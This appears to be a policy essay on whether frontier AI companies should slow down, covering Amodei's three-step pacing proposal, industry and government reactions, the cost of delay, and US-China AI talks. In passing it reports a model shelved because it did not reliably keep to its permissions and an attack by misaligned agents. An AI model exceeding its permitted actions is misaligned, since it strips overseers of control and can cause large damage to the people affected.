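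A company that holds back a finished model can still learn from it and build the next one. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. By November, OpenAI was publishing figures for GPT-6.2. A company does lose revenue by shelving a model, which may eventually mean fewer chips.

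### Trying to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do. He warned that within six to 12 months, stronger agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

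He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access. It did not commit to slowing down unilaterally, which fits the rule it had adopted in February.

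Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster. Musk doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse, but the feedback loop inside each company would continue.

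Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model. His example supports the view that companies can act on problems in their own products without the difficulty of negotiating a common pace. But such a delay doesn't help if the danger is that the whole industry is moving too fast, because it gains no more time than the company's lead over its competitors.

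A joint slowdown also faces legal problems, because competition law often forbids companies to agree to hold back their products. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support, but new laws take time. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that takes two years to pass leaves time for six four-month doublings in AI, a 64-fold increase. Amodei therefore wanted companies to set voluntary standards while governments worked on legislation.

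Six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. An auditor could eventually help to check compliance with such a limit, but the companies would first have to agree on the limit.

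In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. Amodei argued that the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei offered five elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal law that would override stricter state laws.

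Zvi agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but doubts that good management and moderate caution can make it acceptable. He also questions whether Anthropic needs to be in the lead. Amodei's strategy is to show that careful companies can succeed, so that others copy them, and he says a company can do this from second place. If so, the fear of losing a lead is a weaker reason not to slow down. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests that a company can survive some delay. It is unknown how much Anthropic would give up for a year-long slowdown.

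### What delay would cost

The strongest moral argument against slowing down is that people would miss the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

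Slowing down could still prevent more deaths than it caused if it made a catastrophe less likely. With eight billion people alive, a 0.075 percentage point reduction in the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would save six million lives on average. Opponents of delay therefore have to argue that the danger is extremely small, or that slowing down would do almost nothing to reduce it.

The second claim is easier to defend. A delay could set medical progress back by years without making anyone safer if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime, or if less careful developers take the lead. Amodei worries that holding back would leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, so he wants to combine any slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft of AI models.

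### Agreements between governments

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Amodei thinks chip controls would make a slowdown safe for America, but they also give China a reason to distrust the proposal.

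Yet the two governments soon announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions slowing down.

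In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the countries allow. He thinks America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If he is right, American companies could slow down for longer without China's cooperation, but they would still have to cooperate with each other.

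On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. An agreement on speed would need much more, because each country would have to check how fast the other's private models were improving.

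Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its technology restrictions on China, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to respond. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) cites China's foreign ministry as saying that the leaders discussed keeping AI under human control.

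The next day, Trump went further than he had in September. He told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ described this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. Trump gave no details, so the guardrails could range from shared safety tests to a limit on training. At the same briefing, he called for more data centres in the United States, which would add to the computing power that a limit would have to restrain.
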